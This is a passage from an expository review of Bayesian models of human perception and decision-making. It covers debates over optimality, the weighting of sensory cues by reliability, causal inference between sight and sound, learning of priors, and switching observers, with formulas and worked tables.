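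### Optimal by whose standard

Rahnev and Denison's second objection would hold even if people did well in every task. An observer is optimal or suboptimal only relative to a set of assumptions, and there is no neutral way to choose them. One option is to use the prior and loss function the experimenter had in mind, but people may reasonably also care about saving time or effort. Another is to accept whatever the observer assumes and ask only whether their decision follows from it. By that standard, someone who closes their eyes and guesses is optimal, since without evidence no answer is better than another. A third is to blame people only for what they could have controlled, but that is often hard to determine.

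In their commentary, Rani Moran and Konstantinos Tsetsos show how much the best strategy depends on what is assumed about the observer. They simulated an observer who decides between two stimuli but makes random errors after weighing the evidence. Suppose the likelihoods of the stimuli are 0.5 and 0.3. The difference is only 0.2, so a small error can reverse the choice. If the observer first cuts the lower likelihood to a tenth of its value, the difference grows to 0.47 and the same error does less harm. In the simulation, observers who distorted the evidence this way earned more than those who followed Bayes's rule. The standard ideal observer is therefore not the right benchmark for a brain with noise in its later stages.

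Rahnev and Denison conclude that researchers should stop asking whether people are optimal and instead build and test complete observer models. Such a model specifies the likelihood, prior, loss function and decision rule, and researchers should give all four equal attention. They should first describe what information the observer uses, then test plausible alternatives for each component, including decision rules that are not optimal. They should treat any resulting explanation, such as an unusual prior, as a hypothesis to test with other tasks, stimuli and people. Rahnev and Denison hope the surviving explanations will eventually form a "standard observer model", which could predict behaviour in many tasks and need not be Bayesian.

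Testing all the components at once is demanding. Wei Ji Ma recommends in his commentary that researchers fit every combination of the hypotheses, up to 2ⁿ models for n hypotheses with two versions each. When his group compared 32 models of visual working memory this way, many of them fitted equally well. Researchers can then average over models that share a feature, but the data are sometimes too limited to identify the right explanation.

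### Optimality as a working assumption

Stocker agrees that arguing over whether people are "optimal" or "suboptimal" is not useful for comparing models, but he thinks researchers need to assume optimality to find good models in the first place. When a prediction fails, he thinks they should look for a constraint the model left out, as he and Wei did when they explained biases in perceived orientation. He considers it foolish to give up a successful general hypothesis because a specific assumption was too simple.

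Andrew Howes and Richard Lewis argue in their commentary that assuming optimality can even make a theory less flexible. In their example, people press a key in response to a picture and speak in response to a tone. Psychologists had long debated whether the mind handles two such tasks one after the other or at the same time. Both theories could fit the results because their supporters could choose which strategy to assume people used. Howes and Lewis's group removed this freedom by calculating the best strategy under each theory. They set the models' other parameters using each task alone, then predicted performance on both together, and found that the one-after-the-other theory did better. By contrast, the observer models that Rahnev and Denison recommend can use any "plausible" decision rule, which brings back some of the flexibility that Bowers and Davis complained about.

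In their response, Rahnev and Denison accept that assuming optimality can be fruitful, but they warn that researchers who assume it cannot also claim to have discovered that people are optimal. If each failure leads only to a new prior or constraint, no result can count against optimality. The finding is then the new prior or constraint, which needs independent confirmation. This seems right, and it leaves less disagreement than the tone of the debate suggests. Howes and Lewis say they were not testing optimality, and Stocker writes that scientists should judge models solely by how well they explain and predict the data.

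### Testing for Bayes's rule itself

According to Rahnev and Denison, none of the 27 commentaries on their article defended outright the claim that the brain explicitly represents priors and likelihoods and combines them by Bayes's rule. Xue and Rahnev proposed studying this claim in its own right in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition* (2026). They define an explicit-Bayes model as one that applies Bayes's rule as a step in its procedure, even if its prior or rewards are wrong. Some models that rely on sampling do not qualify, even if their designers meant them to approximate Bayesian inference. Simple rules, such as using only the most informative cue, do not qualify either, although other researchers have shown that such a rule can be equivalent to Bayesian inference with an extreme prior.

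To test the hypothesis, a researcher fits models that explicitly apply Bayes's rule, along with rival models, to the same data. If a model that applies the rule fits best, the result supports the hypothesis for that task. Otherwise, the result counts against it. Xue and Rahnev recommend a task simple enough to allow only a few plausible models, but with enough conditions to tell them apart. For example, people might judge which way a striped patch tilts under 64 conditions, which combine four priors, four reward schemes and four levels of contrast.

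The reason for so many conditions becomes clear from the formula for the optimal boundary. With unequal losses, it is

boundary = m − (σ²/Δ) · (ln[prior odds] + ln[loss ratio])

where the loss ratio is the loss from missing a +1 divided by the loss from wrongly answering +1. An explicit-Bayes observer should therefore add the effects of the prior and the rewards, and increase both effects by the same factor when contrast falls. If the observer knows the priors and rewards, the model needs only four adjustable values, one for sensitivity at each contrast, to predict all 64 boundaries. An observer who shifts the boundary by a fixed distance for each prior and reward would give a different pattern. One who had learned a separate boundary for every condition could match the Bayesian pattern, but a model of that observer would need 64 adjustable boundaries.

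However, this design may not distinguish an observer who multiplies probabilities from one who habitually leans towards the more common answer and the better-paid one, and leans further when the image is faint. If the leanings were the right size, both observers would make the same choices, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying. Xue and Rahnev accept that the hypothesis remains undecided when two models give identical outputs, and suggest collecting more data. But if the models agree in every possible condition, more choices of the same kind will not help. Training people on some of the 64 combinations and testing them on the rest without feedback, as in the transfer test, would at least rule out a learned table.

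The most developed evidence so far concerns people's confidence in their perceptual decisions. The comparisons that Xue and Rahnev cite favour a rule that bases confidence on the strength of the evidence over one that bases it on posterior probability, though they call these findings preliminary. They also say that even repeated failures of Bayesian models would show only that the models do not describe how people solve a problem, and would not refute them as descriptions of the problem itself.

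### Real mental states or useful instruments

Philosophers disagree about whether the priors and posteriors in a successful model correspond to anything in the mind. Realists think they do, at least approximately. Instrumentalists use the model to predict and organize observations, without claiming that it describes what happens in the mind. Matteo Colombo and Peggy Seriès defended instrumentalism in 2012, arguing that a model's success in predicting behaviour does not justify concluding that brains carry out Bayesian inference.

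David Danks illustrates the difficulty with simple algebra in his commentary on Rahnev and Denison. A machine that outputs x² − y² might square both numbers and subtract, or it might multiply x + y by x − y, which always gives the same answer. For 5 and 3, the first machine calculates 25 − 9 and the second 8 × 2. An observer who sees only the output, 16, has no reason to believe that any part of the machine computes squares. In the same way, researchers can divide a person's decisions into a prior, a likelihood, a loss function and a decision rule even if the mind has no such parts. Danks accused Rahnev and Denison of forgetting this when they proposed to study the four components one by one. They replied that they had meant the division only as a tool.

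The philosopher Michael Rescorla, the best-known defender of realism, argues that the best explanation of a Bayesian model's success is that it is approximately true, and that people's perceptual systems really do assign something like probabilities to hypotheses. Part of his case is that priors change with experience. When people judge from shading whether a shape bulges outwards, they normally assume that light comes from above. Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst found in 2004 that letting people touch the shapes could shift the assumed direction, and that the shift carried over to a different visual task. This transfer would be surprising if a prior were only part of the researcher's description.

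This is good evidence that both tasks use the same stored assumption about light, and Danks's algebra does not explain it away. It is weaker evidence that the assumption is a probability distribution, because a change in a single stored direction could also affect both tasks. To support that conclusion, an experiment would have to show that people also carry over how certain they are, for example by relying on the assumption less in a new task after learning that light comes from many directions.

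Ned Block, another philosopher, doubts that perception represents probabilities. In a 2018 article, he pointed out that neurons tuned to vertical motion also respond somewhat to horizontal motion, yet something that moves vertically in plain view does not look at all horizontal. He asked why, if perception consisted of probabilities for many directions, we do not experience them. One common answer is that we experience only a sample from the distribution, but Block replied that sampling explains how people decide, not how they perceive. He concluded that the best Bayesian account does not need probabilistic representations. A realist can answer that the probabilities belong to unconscious processing and that only its result reaches awareness. How things look is therefore weak evidence about the underlying processing.

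## Do people weight their senses by reliability?

In early experiments that paired sight with touch or sound, the few people tested came close to both the weights and the precision that reliability weighting predicts. Later experiments tested more people, other cues and more alternative rules. Most confirmed that people rely more on a cue when it is more reliable, but the results have matched the exact predictions less closely.

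### Newer tests on adults

Someone holding a coin by its edge between thumb and index finger can judge its size from the distance between the fingers and from the dent the rim makes in each fingertip. A smaller coin makes a sharper dent. Allen and Goldreich (2026), in *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, tested whether people combine these three cues (one distance and two dents) optimally, use only the best one, or take a plain average. In three experiments, 34 students felt two hidden plastic discs in turn and said which was larger. They wore hard thimbles when judging by finger distance alone and touched the disc with one finger when judging by a dent alone.

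All the discs in the first two experiments were round. Allen and Goldreich's statistical method classified 16 of the 23 participants as optimal, but this is weak evidence because finger distance was often so much more reliable than the dents that an observer who used only the best cue would perform almost as well as an optimal one. When Allen and Goldreich simulated 1,000 people who used only their best cue, the method classified 516 of them as optimal.

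In the third experiment, 11 people compared round discs with oval-like pieces whose width and curvature indicated different sizes. One piece was as wide as a disc of 13 mm radius but curved like one of 7 mm. Someone who relied on finger distance would match it to a 13 mm disc, and someone who averaged all three cues equally would choose a 9 mm disc. The optimal match usually lay between these, depending on how reliable each cue was for that person. The method classified ten of the 11 people as optimal, with an average probability of 0.98, and misclassified simulated best-cue users as optimal 157 times in 1,000. This is good evidence against the best-cue rule and plain averaging. Allen and Goldreich did not test switching between cues, which can produce the same average matches. However, in three of the four conflict conditions people's judgements seemed less variable than with any single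 cue, which switching would not produce.

Kristiansen, Scheller and colleagues (2025), in *Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements*, asked 30 people which of two jars of sand was heavier. Participants looked at the jars, held them without looking, or did both. With both cues, 24 of the 30 were more precise than with their better single cue. If the second cue had been useless, measurement error would have made at most about half of them look more precise, so the group did benefit from having both. Their judgements were still significantly noisier than optimal combination predicts. The two cues were nearly equally reliable, so averaging them with equal weights would come within about 4% of the optimum. The experiment therefore shows that people used both cues, but not that they weighted them by reliability.

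Scheller, Aston and colleagues (2026), in *Learning new perceptual skills*, obtained a result closer to the original ones. In their study, 78 people used a square's size and the difference between the two eyes' images to judge how far away it was. Of the 70 people whose data were usable, 52 were more precise with both cues than with the better cue alone, and the group's precision did not differ significantly from the optimum. When the researchers made the difference between the images noisier, 56 of 60 people relied more on size, and the average change in weight was close to the prediction.

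### Wrong weights and missing gains

Rahnev and Denison divide the failures into two kinds. In some experiments, people combine the cues but give them the wrong weights. Peter Battaglia and colleagues found in 2003 that people locating lights and sounds treated vision as more reliable than it was. Pedro Rosas and colleagues found in 2005 that people judging a surface's slant by sight and touch relied too little on vision. In 2009 David Burr and colleagues found that people judging time intervals relied too much on hearing.

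In other experiments, people do no better with two cues than with one. This is a more serious failure, because they may not be combining the cues at all. It also occurred in some of Rosas's conditions, but his participants felt the surface with a single finger. People normally use several fingers or the whole hand, so the participants may not have known how reliable one finger was. In another apparent failure, from 2014, people seem to have given up some precision to answer faster. An experimenter who measures only precision would count that as a mistake.

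The best evidence that people weight their senses wrongly comes from *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation* (Meijer, Veselič and colleagues, 2019), an attempt to replicate Alais and Burr's experiment with lights and sounds. The researchers registered their methods in advance and tested 36 people, analysing up to 2,600 trials from each. They adjusted the size of the light for each person until sight and hearing were about equally reliable. They also mixed in lights of other sizes so that people could not rely on one stored set of weights.

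With both senses, the group was as precise as predicted, and 24 of the 36 people were significantly more precise than with their better sense alone. But the group gave vision significantly more weight than its reliability justified, as did 20 people individually. The 23 people who reported no conflict between light and sound also relied too much on vision, so noticing the conflict that Meijer and colleagues had introduced does not fully explain the bias.

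People can combine their senses with near-optimal precision even when their weights are moderately wrong, because such errors barely affect precision. With two equally reliable senses, giving vision a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5 raises the standard deviation of the combined estimate by only 2%.

| Experiment | Did people gain from the second cue? | Was the gain as large as predicted? | Were the weights as predicted? |
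|---|---|---|---|
| Meijer and colleagues, sight and sound | Yes | Yes | No, too much on vision |
| Kristiansen and colleagues, sight and touch | Yes | No | Not measured |
| Scheller and colleagues, two visual cues | Yes | No significant difference | No significant difference in how far they changed |

Nobody knows how common such failures are. Rahnev and Denison suspect that they are underreported, because most researchers expect optimality and may treat any other result as a failed experiment. The three teams in the table registered their main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to leave out unwelcome results. All three found that people benefit from a second familiar cue, but in two of the experiments people departed from the optimum.

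### Children

People do not seem to be born able to weight their senses by reliability. In 2008 Monica Gori and colleagues found that children under eight let either sight or touch dominate completely, even when the dominant sense was much less precise. That year Marko Nardini and colleagues found that adults returned an object to its place more precisely when they could use both landmarks and their sense of their own movement, but children up to eight did not. Dekker, Ban and colleagues reported in *Late Development of Cue Integration Is Linked to Sensory Fusion in Cortex* (2015) that adult-like gains in precision appear only at around age 10 or 11.

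This is puzzling because young children's senses are less precise than adults', so they have more to gain from combining them. One possible reason is that their senses are not yet calibrated against each other. Averaging two senses keeps part of any bias in either one, so a child may do better to keep sight and touch separate and use one to correct the other. *Merging familiar and new senses to perceive and act in space* cites an experiment in which children under eight did combine sight and sound, in a task that improved the calibration of each sense. Rahnev and Denison mention two other possible explanations, that children switch between cues or that the neural mechanisms for combining them mature late.

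Adults do not always do better than children. In one experiment, adults combined two visual cues to slant so completely that they could no longer use either on its own, and children outperformed them when the cues disagreed. *How vision and self-motion combine or compete during path reproduction* describes a walking task in which 10- and 11-year-olds combined vision and self-motion nearly optimally but adults did not. Age ten is therefore only a rough guide to when people start combining cues well. The late development suggests that children first have to learn something, which could be how reliable each sense is, how to calibrate the senses, or which mixture of cues works best.

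### Differences between people

Group averages can hide people who never combine cues. In Scheller and colleagues' experiment, 18 of 70 people did no better with two familiar cues than with one. They may have used a different strategy, or measurement noise may have hidden a benefit.

To find out, Scheller and colleagues measured the gain again in a later session. Its repeatability, the share of the variation that comes from stable differences between people, was only 0.24. This implies that about three-quarters of the variation came from measurement error or changes within the same person, although the researchers conclude that it is largely due to true individual differences. Some people probably combine cues better than others, but one session is not enough to identify them.

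Individual differences may be larger when one of the cues is new. Scheller and colleagues also taught people that the pitch of a tone indicated the square's distance. After 336 training trials, 50 of 55 people relied more on pitch when the visual cue became noisier, but only 31 of 63 were more precise with both cues than with the better one alone, and the group as a whole gained no precision. People who switch between cues, choosing the better one more often, would be expected to change their weights without gaining precision.

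Kristiansen and colleagues found much the same when they printed lines on the jars and used the angle of the lines to indicate weight. After about an hour of training, 16 of 30 people did better with both cues, roughly what chance would produce. They then tested six other people much more thoroughly, with 344 trials per condition before and after 12 hours of training. Two people showed a clear gain from having both cues before training and two did afterwards, but only one person did both times. Training improved some people's use of one cue so much that the other could add little.

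### One source or two

Averaging two cues makes sense only if they come from the same thing. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005), in *The combination of vision and touch depends on spatial proximity*, asked six people to judge the gap between two parallel surfaces that they could both see and feel. Their precision was close to optimal when the seen and felt surfaces were in the same place. The benefit of using both senses shrank as the researchers moved the seen and felt surfaces apart, up to 9 cm, and had essentially disappeared at large separations, although participants had been told that what they saw and felt always belonged to one object. Roach, Heron and McGraw (2006), in *Resolving multisensory conflict*, found a similarly gradual change when people judged the rate of flashes or sounds while ignoring a conflicting rate in the other sense.

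Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, proposed that people first work out how probable it is that two signals share a source. Let v be the measured position of a light, a the measured position of a sound, and c the prior probability that they have a common source. Then

P(one source | v, a) = c·L₁ / [c·L₁ + (1 − c)·L₂]

L₁ is the probability of this pair of measurements if both come from one position, and L₂ is their probability if they come from two unrelated positions. Since the observer doesn't know the true positions, both are averages over every possible position s:

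L₁ = ∫ p(v | s) · p(a | s) · p(s) ds

L₂ = ∫ p(v | s) · p(s) ds × ∫ p(a | s) · p(s) ds

If v and a are far apart, no single position makes both of them probable, so L₁ is small compared with L₂. To estimate where the sound came from, the observer averages two answers:

estimate = P(one source) · (estimate from both senses) + P(two sources) · (estimate from sound alone)

Shams and Beierholm (2022) explain in *Bayesian causal inference* that this average is the best response under squared error. With a different loss function, the observer might instead use the estimate for the more probable number of sources.

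To test the model, Körding and colleagues presented 19 people with a brief light, a brief tone or both, each at one of five positions. Participants reported where they saw the light and where they heard the tone. The researchers fitted four values to each person's answers. On average, the noise was 2.14° for sight and 9.2° for hearing, and the prior for positions had a standard deviation of 12.3° around straight ahead. The average prior probability that the light and tone came from the same source was 0.28.

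Suppose someone with these average values measures the sound straight ahead, at 0°, and the light 10° to the right. L₁ is 0.00058 and L₂ is 0.00060, so the pair is about equally probable with one source or two. Because c is only 0.28, the probability of a common source is 0.27. The best estimate of the sound's position would be 9.2° if there were one source and 0° if there were two, and the average weighted by their probabilities is 2.5°. The table shows how this average changes with the position of the light.

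| Measured position of the light | Probability of one source | Estimated position of the sound | Estimate if the person always combined them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 39% | 0° | 0° |
| 5° | 36% | 1.6° | 4.6° |
| 10° | 27% | 2.5° | 9.2° |
| 20° | 7% | 1.3° | 18.4° |

Simple reliability weighting would make the light pull the sound further and further to the right. With causal inference, the pull grows at first and then fades, as it did in people's answers. The causal inference model accounted for 97% of the variance, compared with 56% for a model that always combines the senses. It also fitted better than a model that never combines them and two earlier models with other priors. However, Körding and colleagues estimated the noise levels and c from the same answers the model was meant to explain, which makes the good fit weaker evidence.

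The model also explains an odd finding by Mark Wallace and colleagues. When people said that a light and a sound had different sources, they often heard the sound as further from the light than it really was. According to the model, people tend to report two sources on trials when sensory noise happens to make the sound seem far from the light. Selecting those trials therefore also selects errors that point away from the light, even though the light doesn't push the perceived sound away.

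### Causal inference or a fixed limit

Averaging two cues unless they differ by more than a fixed distance can be almost as accurate as causal inference, but Körding and colleagues did not test this simpler rule. The two strategies differ most clearly when reliability changes. Suppose the person in the example above considers one source and two equally probable (c = 0.5). With the sound straight ahead, two sources become the more probable explanation once the light is more than 9.6° away. If hearing becomes twice as precise, noise is less likely to have caused the difference, so this limit should shrink to 7.2° under causal inference but stay the same under a fixed rule.

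Shams and Beierholm report that Tim Rohe and Uta Noppeney found in 2015 that people accepted a common source over a narrower range of distances when the light was easier to locate. This is evidence against one fixed limit, although people could have learned to use a narrower limit for clearer images.

Acerbi, Dokka and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian comparison of explicit and implicit causal inference strategies*, compared Bayesian causal inference with simpler rules, including a fixed limit on how much two cues can differ and still be assigned the same cause. Participants felt themselves move while watching images that suggested movement in the same or a different direction. They judged whether the two cues had the same cause in one task and which way they were moving in another. Everyone took the difference between the cues into account when judging the cause, but not necessarily in a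 Bayesian way. For several people, the direction judgements alone were consistent with always combining the cues, and Acerbi and colleagues could rule that out only by analysing both tasks together.

The review *Decoding self-motion* (2026) makes the same point more generally. One cue's influence often fades as the cues move apart, but strategies other than Bayesian causal inference can produce this pattern. *Correlation detection as a stimulus computable account for audiovisual perception* (2025) offers a rival explanation in which simple units detect correlations between lights and sounds. When a light and a sound are close together, a population of these units combines them as reliability weighting predicts. The evidence is therefore strong that people take account of whether two signals belong together, but much weaker that they use Bayes's rule to do so.

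### Which failures causal inference explains

Causal inference easily explains why people stop combining cues that are far apart. It can also explain some wrong weights when the conflict is small. Suppose someone in Meijer and colleagues' experiment thought there was a 0.8 probability that the light and sound had a common source, and otherwise reported the light's position. Vision would then get an average weight of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.6, even though both senses were equally reliable. As calculated above, a weight of 0.6 barely reduces precision. Seven participants said, without being asked, that they reported the light's position when the light and sound seemed to come from different places.

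This explanation assumes that people treat vision as the sense to report, even when an experimenter asks about both. *To integrate or not to integrate* describes some evidence that the sense they report matters. People in the experiment gave vision much more weight when they had to report the light than when they had to report the sound. But Battaglia's group explained their similar result differently, proposing that a lifetime of experience makes people expect vision to be more reliable for judging location. Meijer and colleagues consider a third possibility, that a sound makes the light itself easier to locate. We cannot tell from the weights alone which explanation is right.

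Causal inference is less successful at explaining why some people gain nothing from a second cue when the cues agree. Doubt about whether the cues share a source would reduce the gain but not remove it. If two senses are equally reliable and the observer always considers one source and two sources equally probable, the standard deviation of the observer's estimates is about 12% above the optimum but 21% below that of one sense alone. To gain nothing, the observer would have to be almost certain that the cues were unrelated. That is plausible for a tone whose meaning the observer has just learned, but not for most familiar cues. People who hold a jar of sand while looking at it have little reason to doubt that they are seeing and feeling the same jar, although they might doubt that the height of the sand is a good guide to its weight. Rahnev and Denison note that most of the failures they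 list occurred even when the cues gave similar estimates.

### An experiment that could decide the question

Meijer and colleagues came closest to a decisive design, and an experimenter could improve on it by separately measuring how strongly each person expects a light and a sound to share a source. According to *Assessing the Role of the 'Unity Assumption' on Multisensory Integration*, this expectation is stable over time for a given person and task, and people who have a stronger one combine their senses more. In a first session, participants would locate lights and sounds separately so that the experimenter could measure the noise in each sense. They would then be given a light and a sound together, separated by distances from zero to well beyond the point where the two seem unrelated, and report both positions and whether there was one source. The experimenter could use these answers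 to estimate c, the person's expectation of a common source.

In a second session, the experimenter would use new combinations of noise and distance and predict each person's answers without adjusting any values. The reliability of the light would change unpredictably from trial to trial, and participants would get no feedback. In some conditions both senses would be equally reliable, to rule out the best-cue rule, and in others one would be two or three times as noisy as the other, to rule out plain averaging. The cues would agree on some trials and conflict slightly on others. The experimenter should analyse all the trials together, because selecting those on which people reported one source would distort the results, as in Wallace's experiment.

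Each person would need to complete many trials. Even with about 520 for each sense alone and 1,560 for both together, Meijer and colleagues found a significant gain in only two-thirds of individuals. The experimenter would compare causal inference with the best-cue rule, plain averaging, switching, a fixed limit, and a version of causal inference in which people misjudge their senses' reliability. If that last version best predicted the second session, people would be combining their senses in a Bayesian way but with wrong beliefs about reliability. If people who were confident of a common source still gained nothing when the cues agreed, neither causal inference nor reliability weighting would describe their behavior.

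## Do people combine expectations with evidence on each trial?

The formula for averaging two cues also applies to a measurement and a prior, so here too other procedures can produce results that resemble Bayesian averaging. In Körding and Wolpert's reaching experiment, for instance, people could have made much the same average errors by relying on the usual cursor shift on some trials and on what they saw on others, or by using a running average of recent shifts as the prior. To tell these procedures apart, later experimenters examined the full distribution of people's responses, changed the prior during the task, or chose tasks in which the best decision rule depends on the noise.

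### Reproducing a time interval

In 2010, Mehrdad Jazayeri and Michael Shadlen studied how people judge time. They chose time because the standard deviation of people's estimates grows in proportion to the interval, so an experimenter can change the noise just by changing the interval. Six people watched two flashes, then pressed a key when they thought the time since the second flash matched the interval between the two. A spot turned green if they were close enough. In each session the intervals came from one of three overlapping ranges, and every interval in that range was equally common. People usually practised for about 500 trials before the main data collection.

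Participants' reproductions shifted towards the middle of the range of intervals in each session, so they reproduced the same interval differently when the range changed. The shift was stronger for longer intervals, which people measure less precisely, as expected if people rely more on the prior when their measurements are noisier.

Jazayeri and Shadlen compared three ways of turning a measurement into an estimate. An observer could ignore the prior and choose the interval that makes the measurement most probable, choose the peak of the posterior, or choose its mean. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10% of the interval, and the observer measures 847 ms. The three rules then give these estimates:

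| Range of intervals | Prior ignored | Peak of the posterior | Mean of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 494–847 ms | 839 ms | 839 ms | 789 ms |
| 671–1,023 ms | 839 ms | 839 ms | 853 ms |
| 847–1,200 ms | 839 ms | 847 ms | 928 ms |

The estimate without a prior is slightly below 847 ms because measurements of longer intervals vary more, which makes any particular measurement less likely. Since the prior is flat within each range, it moves the peak only when it would otherwise fall outside the range. The prior moves the mean much more, because the range cuts off one side of the likelihood.

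The rule that ignores the prior could not explain the shift. The peak rule predicted too little bias and too much variability for all six people, whereas the posterior mean matched both. Each model had only two adjustable values, one for noise in measuring the interval and one for noise in reproducing it. Values fitted to the short and long ranges also predicted the results for the middle range. Jazayeri and Shadlen stress that they needed the variability to reach this conclusion, because several Bayesian models could have explained the bias by itself.

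This is good evidence that people's responses resembled the posterior mean, but people need not have computed a posterior to produce them. Jazayeri and Shadlen favoured the idea that the brain learns to convert measurements directly into responses, without separately representing the prior and the likelihood. Hundreds of practice trials with feedback could have taught people such a conversion. *The Temporal Context in Bayesian Models of Interval Timing* (Sadibolova and Terhune, 2022) reports that people's estimates also depend on the preceding trials, as well as on the overall distribution of intervals.

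In a later version of the task, people sometimes measured the interval twice before reproducing it. The second measurement helped them, but less than it would have helped an ideal observer. Their responses were consistent with a simpler procedure, in which they predicted when the next flash would come and adjusted their estimate based on the error.

### Two peaks instead of one

The best evidence for switching comes from *A Switching Observer for Human Perceptual Estimation* (Laquitaine and Gardner, 2018). In the main experiment, 12 people watched a cloud of moving dots and reported its direction. Only 6, 12 or 24% of the dots moved in that direction, and the rest moved at random. Across trials, the directions clustered around 225°, with a standard deviation of 10, 20, 40 or 80° in different blocks, and people saw the correct direction after each report. Nine people did a second task, in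 which the contrast of the image varied.

The mean and variability of people's estimates agreed very well with those of a basic Bayesian observer, which multiplies a single-peaked prior by a single-peaked likelihood. But the distribution of people's estimates had two peaks, one near the middle of the prior and one near the direction of the dots, whereas the Bayesian observer's would have had a single peak between them.

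Suppose the dots move 40° away from the prior mean, and the prior and the measurement noise each have a standard deviation of 20°. If we treat directions as positions on a line, the Bayesian observer's estimates average 20° from the prior mean, and only about 6% fall within 5° of it. If someone instead reports the prior mean on half the trials and the measurement on the other half, their reports also average 20° from the prior mean, but about 51% fall within 5° of it.

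Laquitaine and Gardner's switching model follows the prior more often when it is narrow and the evidence is weak. Chan (2023), in *Investigation of switching thresholds in the Switching Observer model*, gives the rule as

probability of reporting the prior mean = concentration of the prior / (concentration of the prior + concentration of the evidence)

For narrow distributions, concentration nearly equals one over the variance. The fraction of trials on which the switching observer follows the prior is therefore close to the weight a Bayesian observer would give the prior, so their average estimates agree. The switching model fitted the data better than the basic Bayesian observer and several other Bayesian observers.

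Laquitaine and Gardner describe switching as a way to approximate Bayesian optimality. As calculated earlier, however, a switching observer's estimates are less precise than a Bayesian observer's if both have the same sensory noise. As Chan describes the models, the researcher infers that noise from people's reports. A Bayesian model can then match a switching observer's greater variability if its sensory noise is set higher, so the match does not show that people were as precise as their senses allowed.

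In a student research project, Chan refitted the models to data from five of the 12 people. Two peaks appeared again, although they were less distinct in one person whose reports were widely scattered. A hybrid model, in which the observer combines prior and evidence on some trials and switches between them on others, fitted best by a small margin. For one person, the estimated share of Bayesian trials was 23%. With so few people and such a small advantage, this is only weak evidence that anyone uses both procedures.

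Some other kinds of Bayesian observer could produce two peaks. Drawing a single sample from the posterior would make reports more variable, but they would still form one peak if the posterior has only one. The model in *Fractional neural sampling as a theory of spatiotemporal probabilistic computations* avoids this problem because its samples occasionally make long jumps. The posterior could also have two peaks if the observer believes that either the prior or the evidence is sometimes badly misleading. An observer who reports the higher peak would then follow the prior on some trials and the evidence on others.

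A simpler possibility is that on some trials people see no overall direction, which seems plausible when only 6% of the dots move together. On those trials the posterior is the same as the prior, so the best response is to report the prior mean. If people combined prior and evidence on the other trials, their reports would still have two peaks, even though they never ignored evidence they had.

An experimenter could separate this explanation from switching by showing the same direction with the same proportion of coherent dots under two priors. In the example above, a switching observer should report the prior mean on 50% of trials when the prior's width is 20°, and on 20% of trials when it is 40°. People who missed the motion would report the prior mean equally often under both priors, and their other reports would be closer to the direction of the dots under the wider one.

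Estimates can also form two peaks for a reason unrelated to the prior. In *Perceptual learning improves discrimination but does not reduce distortions in appearance* (2025), people estimated directions close to a boundary between two categories. In 63% of the distributions of their estimates, there were two peaks, one on each side of the boundary, as if people had first chosen a category and then a direction within it. Researchers therefore have to consider the peaks' locations as well as their number.

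### Keeping track of a changing prior

Outside the laboratory, people aren't told when a prior changes. Norton, Acerbi and colleagues (2019), in *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability*, asked 11 people to sort tilted ellipses into two categories. The probability of category A was 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 or 0.8, and changed to another of these values every 80 to 120 trials. Participants knew that it might change, but not when or by how much. They were told the correct category after every trial.

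In one version, people chose a category. In the other, before the ellipse appeared, they rotated a line to show where they would put the boundary. This let the researchers measure the boundary on every trial instead of inferring it from many choices.

The ideal observer in this task considers every possible time since the last change and every possible current probability, and weights them by how well they explain the categories seen so far. Norton and colleagues compared it with simpler procedures, including a running average with a bias towards equal odds. With C equal to 1 after an A and 0 after a B, that procedure is

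new average = a·C + (1 − a)·old average

probability used = w·average + (1 − w)·0.5

In the main comparison, the biased running average fitted best in both versions. The next best model was a Bayesian observer with a wrong belief about how often the probability changes. The average gap between the two corresponds to each person's responses being about 8,000 times as probable under the running average. But the running average did no better than a more flexible Bayesian observer, which favoured equal odds and could be wrong about both the timing of changes and the possible probabilities. Norton and colleagues prefer the running average because it is simpler.

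The fitted value of a was about 0.2, so people seemed to give most weight to only the last few trials. At that rate, five A's in a row raise the average from 0.5 to 0.84, although such a run has a 3% chance of occurring when both categories are equally common. People's boundaries kept moving while the true probability stayed the same. The value of w was 0.58 when people chose a category and 0.74 when they set the line. If the true probability is 0.8, these weights give average probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.72. Putting those probabilities into the formula for the optimal boundary shifts it only about 50% and 70% as far as it should move.

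These results count against ideal learning of the prior more than against Bayesian combination. The observer in the running-average model still uses the estimated probability to calculate the best boundary, as a Bayesian observer would. A rule that moved the boundary after each mistake, without estimating a probability, fitted worse. But sensory noise stayed the same throughout, so people did not have to keep the probability separate from the noise, and the experiment could not test whether they did.

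A running average with a fixed rate doesn't explain every task either. In *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities* (2024), 96 people estimated a changing probability, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with the ideal observer's. They learned faster after a change, which a fixed rate does not allow. In *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* (2015), people adding up evidence over time also adapted to different rates of change. They did so imperfectly, but the ideal model described their choices better than two simpler adaptive models. Norton and colleagues' participants had less reason to adjust their rate of learning, because changes were rare.

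### A boundary that should move with the noise

When two categories are equally common and equally spread out, the best boundary is midway between them whatever the sensory noise, so an observer can choose optimally without knowing the noise. In 2013 Ahmad Qamar, Wei Ji Ma and colleagues tested humans and monkeys on a task that does require knowing it. Both categories of tilted patterns had the same average tilt, but one had a narrow spread of tilts and the other a broad spread. The best policy is to choose the narrow category when the tilt appears close to the average, and the broad one otherwise.

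If the standard deviation of the noise is σ, and those of the narrow and broad categories are σ₁ and σ₂, the measurements have variances of

A = σ² + σ₁² and B = σ² + σ₂²

The two categories are equally probable where the two Gaussian curves cross, at a distance k from the average tilt given by

k² = [A·B / (B − A)] · ln(B/A)

A clearly visible tilt of 8° probably comes from the broad category. If the image is faint, the same measurement could easily come from the narrow category plus noise, so the boundary should move outwards. With standard deviations of 3° and 12° for the categories, the best boundaries are as follows:

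| Standard deviation of the noise | Best boundary | Accuracy with the best boundary | Accuracy with a fixed boundary of 6.6° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5.2° | 79.1% | 77.7% |
| 3° | 6.6° | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| 5° | 8.3° | 68.4% | 67.7% |
| 10° | 12.6° | 59.6% | 57.3% |

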